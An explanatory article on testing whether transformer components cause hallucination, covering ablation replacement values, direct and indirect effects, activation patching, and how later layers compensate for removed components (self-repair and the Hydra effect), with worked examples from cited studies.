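# Self-repair and ablation artifacts in testing whether model components cause hallucination

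## What would show that a component causes hallucination?

Large language models, which are neural networks that generate text one small piece at a time, sometimes produce fluent text that is false or that nothing in the input supports. Researchers call this hallucination, and several groups have tried to trace it to particular components of the network. A component is any part whose output an experimenter can change separately, such as a layer, an attention head, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of internal activity. The usual test is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces the component's output so that it no longer carries information about the current input, then runs the model and checks whether the hallucinations change. How to interpret the result depends on how the rest of the network responds and on what value replaces the output.

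### What counts as a hallucination

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as generated content that is factually incorrect or that the context does not support. These are quite different failures, and researchers have to choose something they can count in each study.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, mostly count wrong answers. They asked a model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection ten times each, and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. Refusals did not count as wrong answers. They also wrote questions about things that do not exist, such as who manufactures a medicine called "volor pri octacap", so that any confident answer would be made up. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) deals with models that take both images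 and text, in cases where a premise in the text contradicts the image. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) deals with fabricated references.

The benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025) sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. Extrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic ones with the input. Under this definition, an answer that matches the training data but has since gone out of date is a factual error, not a hallucination. Labels based on a quiz's answer key cannot separate the two, so a neuron that tracks wrong answers on TriviaQA may partly track errors that the model reproduces from its training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. The choice also affects what a causal test can show, because evidence that a component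 causes wrong quiz answers is not evidence that it causes false descriptions of images.

### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. The network consists of layers, and every layer adds its output to the stream:

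new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which bring in information from the current and earlier token positions. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, using thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. Instead of neurons, some researchers study learned features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent activations with a few active units.

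After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the stream by its overall size. A matrix then converts the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model emits a token, appends it to the text, and starts again.

The components' outputs add up, so a researcher can calculate how much each one contributes to a given logit, as long as the divisor in the final normalisation stays at its original value. Each component's input also includes the outputs of all earlier components, so changing one component in a causal test can alter the output of every component after it.

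### Predicting hallucination and driving it

To choose their neurons, Gao and colleagues measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to its layer's total output while the model was producing an answer. They then fitted a logistic regression classifier to predict from these measurements whether the answer was a hallucination. A penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, usually fewer than one in a thousand, are the H-Neurons. In the model Mistral-7B, a classifier using these neurons correctly labelled 78.4% of TriviaQA answers, compared with 61.7% for one using the same number of random neurons.

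That is a result about prediction. A neuron might be more active before wrong answers because it helps to produce them, or because it responds to something that goes along with them, such as an unfamiliar name in the question, without influencing what the model writes. The classifier would select it in either case. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a causal claim needs an intervention. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* takes the same position, and its experiments suppress the selected neurons, amplify them, and compare the effect of suppressing them with that of suppressing an equal number of random neurons.

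In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place such claims on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If activity in a layer predicts refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not whether the model uses that information. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim an effect on the prompts tested. Evidence from these two lower rungs does not settle the counterfactual question of whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if its activity had been different.

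Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. The figure depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates". They blame the field's findings less than its unsettled vocabulary, of which "hallucination neuron" is an example.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a transformer as a causal graph. Each component's output is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first helps to determine the second. To intervene, an experimenter replaces a node's computed value with a chosen one and lets the rest of the computation run. The experimenter knows the graph exactly and can set any node, whereas researchers who study patients or economies usually have to guess at the graph and can seldom set its variables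 at will. However, most of the nodes in a transformer have no obvious meaning.

The "effect" of a component is ambiguous even when an experimenter can intervene on it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill may therefore raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy, and a trial that compares women who take it with women who do not measures only the sum of these effects.

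The total effect of a component is the change in the output when the component changes and later components can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the output when the component changes but every later component keeps its value from the original run. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the component keeps its original value but later components take the values they would have had if it had changed.

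An example with three nodes shows how far these can differ. Suppose a model is about to give a wrong answer, and let Y be the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's. An early component A contributes 4 to Y. A later component B depends on A and contributes 3 − A/2, so Y = A + B. The experimenter ablates A by setting it to zero.

| Run | A | B | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4 | 1 | 5 | |
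| Total effect: A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Direct effect: A removed, B held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Indirect effect: A kept, B set to 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | +2 |

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which here would be 2 points of the wrong answer's lead, even though A was supplying 4 of the 5. If B followed a slightly different rule, 5 − A, the intact run would look exactly the same, but removing A would leave Y at 5, so the ablation would show no effect.

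In the table, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Pearl shows that this holds in linear models but can fail in others. Suppose Y cannot rise above 5. The total effect is still −2 and the direct effect still −4, but the indirect effect is now zero. B's response adds 2 points when A is removed, but it can't add anything while A is in place because Y is already at its limit. Transformers are also nonlinear. The final normalisation is enough to stop the effects from simply adding up, because its divisor depends on everything in the stream. McGrath and colleagues therefore keep the divisor at its original value when they calculate direct effects.

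### Necessary, sufficient, and in which model

A component is necessary for a hallucination if removing its contribution stops the hallucination, and sufficient if inserting its contribution produces one. Researchers can test both with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. They run the model on two similar prompts, only one of which leads it to hallucinate. Copying the component's activation from the non-hallucinating run into the hallucinating run tests necessity, and copying in the other direction tests sufficiency.

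Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither result implies the other, and explain why with two simple circuits. In an "and" circuit, a behaviour occurs only when components A and B are both active, so removing either one stops it, but inserting either one alone does nothing. In an "or" circuit, either component is enough, so inserting either one produces the behaviour, but removing one changes nothing because the other is still there. A researcher who only ablates components one at a time will therefore find both components of the "and" circuit but miss both components of the "or" circuit.

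Philosophers call the "or" case overdetermination. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) borrows a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. The bottle would have broken without either one of the throws, so a test that only checks whether the effect still happens when one throw is removed would identify neither as a cause. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Mueller counts backup components in language models as preemption. These components matter little in the intact model and more once another component has been removed. As of 2024, he knew of attested cases of preemption in large language models but none of strict overdetermination, since components that push towards the same output usually add to one another and so each have a measurable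 effect. He recommends both ablating a component where it is active and injecting activity where it is not.

Even a clean pair of results supports only limited conclusions. Patching experiments usually report an average over many prompts, and Joshi and colleagues point out that an average shift does not establish that a component was necessary on any particular prompt. A component can also be sufficient without being the one the model normally relies on.

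Backup components also make it unclear which model a causal claim describes. Suppose that component A causes a false answer in the intact model, and that after A is removed, component B causes the same answer. McGrath and colleagues ask which of the two should be called responsible and leave the question open. People usually care about the intact model, since that is the one users talk to, but every ablation result is an observation of the altered model.

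### Two ways to be wrong

This gap between the two models allows two opposite errors. One is to dismiss a component that matters. If later components make up for its loss, which researchers call self-repair, the output hardly changes. An experimenter who looks only at the total effect cannot distinguish that component from one that never did anything.

The other error is to blame hallucination on a component that plays no part in it. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every prompt, whether the model's answer is true or false. It cannot explain why the model hallucinates on one question and not on another. But the later layers were trained with that 10 always present, so setting it to zero gives them an off-distribution activation, an internal state that the model does not produce on natural inputs. The answers may get worse, and some of the new mistakes will count as hallucinations. Heimersheim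 and Nanda note that an activation of zero has no special meaning. For some components, it is a very unusual value.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, set hallucination neurons to zero and found no significant change in the hallucination rate. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, suppressed neurons chosen by a similar method and found a small but significant change in accuracy. Self-repair could have hidden a real effect in the first experiment, and an unnatural activation could have created a spurious effect in the second. The headline numbers alone are not enough to tell whether either happened.

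## What should replace a component's output when it is removed?

Every ablation replaces a component's output with some value, which the later layers process like any other input. Researchers mostly use one of five kinds of value. In the table, a(x) is the component's output on input x, and a donor is an input that supplies a replacement value.

| Ablation | Replacement for a(x) | Question it answers |
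|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What would the network do if someone deleted the component? |
| Mean | The average of a over a reference set of inputs | What would it do if the component gave the same typical output every time? |
| Resample | a(x′), where the donor x′ is a random input | What would it do if the component responded to an unrelated input? |
| Matched counterfactual | a(x*), where the donor x* resembles x except in one chosen respect | How much of the difference between x and x* reaches the output through the component? |
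| Optimal | The constant that disturbs the model's predictions least on average | How well could the rest of the network do without the component's information about the input? |

Only zero ablation is equivalent to deleting a component. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this equivalence to build smaller models for single tasks. If zeroing an attention head does little harm to performance on the task, they delete the head's parameters, since adding zeros to the residual stream changes nothing. After mean ablation they can also delete the parameters, but must leave a constant vector in the head's place.

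*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts to explain the difference:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average output and δ(x) is the deviation from it on input x. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Since μ is the same on every input, like the constant output of 10 in the earlier example, only δ(x) can help explain why a model hallucinates on one prompt and not on another.

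The choice of replacement can even change which circuit is correct, where a circuit is the set of connections between components that performs a task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny transformer whose weights encode a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy from another input.

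Earlier researchers had scored three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. All three methods, however, used or approximated resample ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on single connections and scored all three against the resample circuit, which each recovered perfectly.

### One feature, four verdicts

Suppose a learned feature has a value of 6 when a model gives a hallucinated answer and 4 when it gives a faithful one. Each unit adds 0.5 to the output margin, which is the hallucinated answer's logit minus the faithful answer's. For simplicity, assume that the reference set contains equal numbers of both cases, that no later component compensates, and that the divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed. An experimenter replaces the 6 in the hallucinated case.

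| Replacement | New reading | Change in margin | Verdict it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | The feature is a major cause of the hallucination |
| Mean | 5 | −0.5 | The feature makes a slight contribution |
| Faithful donor | 4 | −1 | The feature carries part of the difference between the two cases |
| Hallucinated donor | 6 | 0 | The feature plays no part |

The arithmetic is right in every row. If the margin started at 2, only zero ablation would make the model switch to the faithful answer. A study that counted hallucinations would then report that zero ablation eliminated the hallucination and the other methods had no effect.

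Zeroing the feature in the faithful case also lowers the margin, by 2, so 2 of the 3 points in the first row come from a level of activity that is present whether or not the model hallucinates. Using the faithful donor measures the remaining point, which is the number most relevant to why this answer is hallucinated and the other is not. But the two cases have to be alike in other ways. If the hallucinated answer is about an obscure person and the faithful one is about a famous person, the gap between 6 and 4 may reflect fame.

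The hallucinated donor tests nothing here, because it replaces one 6 with another. Resample ablation would use each kind of donor about half the time, so the changes of 0 and −1 would average −0.5, the same as mean ablation. The two methods agree only because the margin in this example increases linearly with the feature.

### What can go wrong with each value

The further a component's mean output μ is from zero, the more zero ablation measures the loss of μ. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) takes the 1% of a model's units most closely linked to each of several grammatical phenomena, sets them to zero or to a mean, and compares how far accuracy falls. The drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, where mean activations are about a ten-thousandth or less. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and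 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often differ significantly from zero. GPT-2 is one of the most heavily studied models in the field, so many published ablation results come from a model in which zero is an especially poor substitute for the mean.

Zeroing a component's output can also be done at the wrong point in the computation. GPT-2 joins the outputs of its attention heads into one vector, which a matrix then mixes. Setting one head's slice of the vector to zero removes that head only if it is done before the mixing, because afterwards the same slice contains an arbitrary part of every head's contribution. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed the slice after the mixing, and tested both versions on a task where GPT-2 has to repeat a sequence of words. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions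 had a correlation of 0.057, and none of the five heads that looked most important under one version were in the top five under the other.

The mean avoids the first problem but may be a value that no input produces. Suppose a component outputs 5 when a question is about a person and −5 when it is about a place. Its mean over a balanced set is 0, a value the later layers never receive from it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) shows that the mean would be the best single guess under squared error if everything after the component were linear, but that it can be arbitrarily bad in a nonlinear network.

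A mean can also leak information. Li and Janson used prompts of different lengths, and only the longest reached the last token position. The mean at that position would have been that prompt's own activation, so they pooled the later positions. Miller and colleagues found that their scores for one GPT-2 circuit rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts.

Resampling always inserts a value that the component actually produces, but that value may conflict with the rest of the residual stream. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information about the current input, or it can "spoof" by adding false information. Spoofing may lead later layers to treat the input as a different one, or the false information may combine with the true information into something that never occurred in training.

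One example is a classifier with two inputs and two labels that relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, a sensible output would be 50% for each label, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component is instead given the value it has on the other input, the classifier puts all its confidence on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. An experiment meant to measure the effect of removing information (deletion) would then measure the effect of supplying false information (spoofing).

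Resampling is also noisy, because the result depends on which donor is drawn. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a component's effect as a random variable that depends on both the input and the donor. Even when they computed effects exactly in GPT-2, the effects varied widely between inputs of the same kind. Averaging over many donors reduces the noise but doesn't remove the spoofing.

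A matched counterfactual limits the contradictions because the donor shares most of its text with the original input, but it may leave useful information in place. Li and Janson call this kind of ablation partial because the donor depends on the input, unlike total ablations such as zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, where the replacement is independent of the input.

Good pairs are also hard to construct outside simple tasks. For hallucination, pairing a question about an invented medicine with the same question about a real one changes both whether the name is familiar and whether the answer is made up, so the experiment could not separate the two effects.

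Patching in a value from a donor input and deleting the component can also lead to different conclusions about the same component. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a margin of −1, and the model's decision changes if the margin rises above zero. Deleting either one raises the margin only to −0.5, so neither looks necessary. Now suppose one of them contributes +1 on the donor input. Patching in that value raises the margin by 1.5, to 0.5, so the component looks sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that such cases exist for any number of components from two upwards. Patching depends on how the component's value differs between the two inputs, while deletion depends only on its value on the present one, and in general neither quantity bounds the other.

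### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's proposal starts from the best performance that a model could achieve without a given component. Let M(X) be the intact model's prediction on input X, and let M(X, a) be its prediction with the component's output fixed at a. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimises

g(a) = average over X of L(M(X, a), M(X))

Here L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The intact model's loss against itself is zero, so g(a*) is also the loss gap, the extra loss that the ablation causes. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

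The paper proves that no total ablation gives a smaller loss gap than replacing the component's output with the optimal constant, a*. A total ablation picks its replacement without regard to the input, either as a fixed constant or as a random draw. Its loss gap is therefore the average of g(a), the loss gap for a constant a, over the values it uses, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum, g(a*). The paper argues that any excess over this minimum must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant gives the network no more information about the input than other total ablations do.

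The excess was large. Li and Janson ablated GPT-2's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks one at a time on the indirect object task, in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. The second column below gives the optimal gap as a share of each method's own gap, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from matched counterfactuals, which replace the names in the prompt with random other names.

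| Ablation | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with matched counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, the three older total ablations mostly measured the effect of the replacement value for a typical component in this experiment. Matched counterfactuals came close to the optimum for the median component, but their mean gap was more than eight times the optimum's, so they must have done far more damage through some components than through others.

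Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation can still leave some spoofing, because a component may normally carry such precise information that no constant is neutral. They also acknowledge that the constant may activate mechanisms the intact model was not using, though they think this unlikely on complex tasks, where spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The existence of backup components is a reason to doubt that argument. Later layers can respond to the constant during the search for a*, so the search will favour a constant that makes good use of backups. A small loss gap therefore does not show that the component was unused in the intact model.

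The constant selected also depends on the inputs. In the feature example, a search that minimizes squared error in the margin would select 5 for a balanced set of answers and 6 for a set of only hallucinated answers. Replacing the feature with 6 would change nothing on the hallucinated answers. Because the loss compares the ablated model with the intact one, even on false answers, a search run only on hallucinated answers selects the constant that best preserves the hallucinations. A small gap would mean only that the model can produce them without the component's information.

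### How often does the choice change the result?

Some recent work finds that the choice between zeros and means matters little. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, removed each circuit, and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. They did this once replacing the removed outputs with zeros and once replacing them with means. For circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the two sets of losses correlated at 0.90 or higher at every threshold they tried for including a component. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.98. Their main conclusions held with both replacements.

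They removed whole circuits, though, and measured large drops in accuracy. Rankings of single components vary more with the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well ablating one head at a time identifies known backup heads in GPT-2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random values of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements.

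Circuits can also fail completely under a different replacement value. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything outside it, which may be most of the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for a Python documentation task that were found and tested using replacement values from matched donors. Under mean ablation, two of them fell to 0.00 accuracy, while a third, in a different model, still scored 0.92. The results suggested that circuits are more sensitive to the replacement value when more connections are ablated.

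*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a different inconsistency under zero ablation in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Keeping one comparison set of heads and zeroing the rest preserved about 70% of the model's accuracy, but zeroing that same set reduced accuracy by less than 6%. Other heads may have been able to perform the same function, or zeroing the rest may have removed interfering heads.

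The replacement value also affects which circuit a search finds. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran one search method with three kinds of replacement value and measured how far the resulting circuits' behaviour differed from the full model's. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, the error was 0.03 with matched counterfactuals, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

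This result may understate how well optimal ablation works, because Mueller and colleagues tested every circuit with matched counterfactuals, which favours circuits found with them. To save computation, they also learned the constants separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson learn the two together. The order reversed slightly on a model trained to contain a known circuit, where means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and matched counterfactuals 0.73 (higher is better).

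The choice of replacement matters most when the effect is small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divides a task's inputs into bands and tests whether a circuit extracted from one band works better on that band than on others. With resample ablation, the circuits had a small advantage on their own bands, and it was statistically significant in every model. With mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it disappeared. Zero ablation also removed most of the accuracy of the larger models, which left little performance to compare.

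Researchers must also choose how much of the network to replace, and how strongly. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines any intervention score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated rule for generating interventions. One experiment compared a small image classifier with a compressed version that kept half the units of one layer. In both networks, the experiment replaced some of those units' values with values from a donor image. The two networks gave the same answer in 99% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, and in 69% when the chance was 50%.

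When a study suppresses a handful of neurons and reports a small change in hallucination or accuracy, its result is closer to the fragile cases than to Li and Subramani's large drops. Repeating the experiment with a second replacement value could change the conclusion.

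## How much do later layers compensate for a removed component?

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, an ablation may barely change the output because later components make up for the loss. The best-documented case is GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on the indirect object task.

### Three heads and eight backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of their names. The right completion is the other name. They measured the margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences and was positive in 99.3% of them.

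The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and three "name-mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When they simulated a name-mover head attending to a name, that name was among the head's five most promoted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

When Wang and colleagues removed these three heads by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, the margin fell by only 5%, much less than expected if these heads put the answer into the output. They then searched for the heads with the largest direct effect on the margin after the removal, and called the top eight backup name-movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like name-movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both,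 and two copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a similar experiment with zero ablation and a different set of sentences. Removing the three name-movers reduced the margin by 0.28 (11%), from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise was protecting the margin, the experimenters removed the name-movers again while holding the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so other components probably compensated when the backups could not.

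Removing the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If the heads had worked independently, the ratio would have been 1. Removing heads one at a time would therefore have underestimated the group's effect. Counting right answers instead of measuring the margin would probably have revealed even less of the effect, since an average margin of 2.29 still comfortably favours the right name.

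### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a larger model recalling facts, and named it the Hydra effect. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family, and 1,209 prompts that need a fact to complete, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred next token. They calculated the direct effect by passing the layer's output through the final matrix with the normalisation divisor fixed. They measured the total effect using resample ablation, averaged over activations from 15 other prompts.

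For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers, which have few layers after them to respond. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, as expected of layers that mainly prepare information for later ones.

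To find out where the missing effect had gone, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In one example they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later feed-forward layers had been lowering the preferred token's logit, and they now lowered it less. The researchers added up all these changes:

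compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They compared this sum with the ablated layer's own direct effect across all the prompts. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. The slope of the line, which measures the size of the compensation, was below one at every layer past the thirteenth, so on average the later layers did not fully restore the output. When middle layers were ablated, compensation was strongest, and later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

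### Erasure and self-repair

A toy model by McGrath and colleagues contains two different reasons why removing a component might change nothing. An input u sets the value of a component, x = u. A later component f responds to it, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

The experimenter sets x to 0. The output stays the same under either of these rules:

- Erasure: f = −x.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

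With u = 4, the runs look like this:

| Run | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Erasure, x removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Self-repair, x removed | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The total effect of removing x is 0 under both rules. The direct effect is −4 under both, since holding f at its original value takes y from 4 to 0 under self-repair and from 0 to −4 under erasure. If y were a false answer's lead, x would supply all of it under self-repair, but under erasure the later component would always cancel x before it could affect the answer. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter also has to measure the later component's contribution in the intact model, which is 0 under self-repair and −4 under erasure. McGrath and colleagues saw signs of both in Chinchilla, where attention layers replaced lost contributions and feed-forward layers reduced their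 counteracting ones.

### Is dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had learned to compensate for removed components because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model also compensated, and it was trained without dropout or the related technique of skipping whole layers. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, though it could still strengthen the effect in models trained with it.

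It is unclear why models learn to compensate for ablation, since nobody ablates them in ordinary use and the spare capacity seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favor networks that can compensate, but they did not test this.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether single heads show the same effect on ordinary text. They defined

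self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

where the logit is that of the token that actually comes next. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to this logit directly, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when an experimenter ablates the head. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the earlier three-node example, where the total effect was −2 and the direct effect −4, it would be 2.

For a head with a direct effect of 0.5, the possible results range widely:

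| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components do worse without the head |
| −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection, so the prediction improves without the head |

Rushing and Nanda call the first case downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair.

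"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" tested each attention head in Pythia-1B by resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on a different input. The test used a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training text. The paper also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. A typical head has a noticeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so the paper averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. In every model family, the model compensated for the removal of many later-layer heads. The compensation was incomplete on average, so removing a head usually still made predictions slightly worse.

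Self-repair varies widely around these averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual tokens for four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount differed enormously between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. For the other two, the direct effect was a poor predictor of the change in the logit. One of these had large direct effects on many tokens, which suggests that later components compensated for nearly all of its loss. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for every late head, fits the data.

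They also warn against expressing self-repair as a percentage. If a head's direct effect on a token is 0.01 and the logit rises by 0.02 when the head is removed, self-repair is 0.03, or 300%. A few such tokens can dominate an average. They did estimate percentages for one source of self-repair, the change in the final normalisation. To keep these figures readable, they used only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each percentage to between 0 and 100. They describe the result, about 30% of a head's direct effect, as a rough indication.

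The definition is also limited to heads that push towards the answer directly. A head that only passes information to later heads has a direct effect near zero. If another component took over its function after an ablation, the logit would stay the same and the formula would give a self-repair of zero, as it would for a head that did nothing. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that they measured only the repair of direct effects. The formula would likewise miss self-repair for neurons that influence hallucination by changing what later layers do.

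### Larger and newer models

Compensation also seems to depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, on the indirect object task. In each model, they zeroed the heads that copy the right name, in order of importance, until the zeroed heads' direct contributions to the margin totalled roughly 0.8. They then measured how far the margin actually fell. In another run, they held the main compensating heads at their original outputs to stop them from compensating.

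| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Share restored | Fall with compensating heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% | 0.728 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% | 0.815 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% | 0.464 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% | 1.770 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% | 0.905 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% | 1.018 |

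The three smaller models overcorrected, ending with a slightly larger margin than before the removal, while the three larger ones restored less than half of the lost margin. An experimenter who relied on the total effect would conclude that the copying heads in the smaller models do nothing for the task, or even hinder it.

In the three larger models, when the copying heads were removed and the compensating heads were held fixed, the margin fell by more than the copying heads had been contributing (last column). Other changes in the network must therefore have lowered the margin further, and the compensating heads were counteracting them. The share restored can thus be low even when the helpful response is strong, because a strong harmful response offsets much of it.

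The results also depended on how much the experimenters removed. When Gupta and colleagues removed a direct contribution of 0.5, the 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 and the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.12. When they removed the top ten heads from each model, the share restored fell from about 80% in the smallest model to about 29% in the largest, but those ten heads contributed between 1.3 and 3.7 to the margin, depending on the model.

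Later layers also compensated for milder damage. In the 410-million-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten copying heads at deliberately low precision, which left the heads running but reduced their direct contribution by 1.70, while the margin fell by only 0.54. In a separate comparison with better rounding, the share of the reduction that reached the output was again higher in larger models, rising from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% across the OPT family.

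If the trend continued, ablation would be more reliable in large models than in small ones. But these results come from one templated task, and the largest model tested had only 12 billion parameters.

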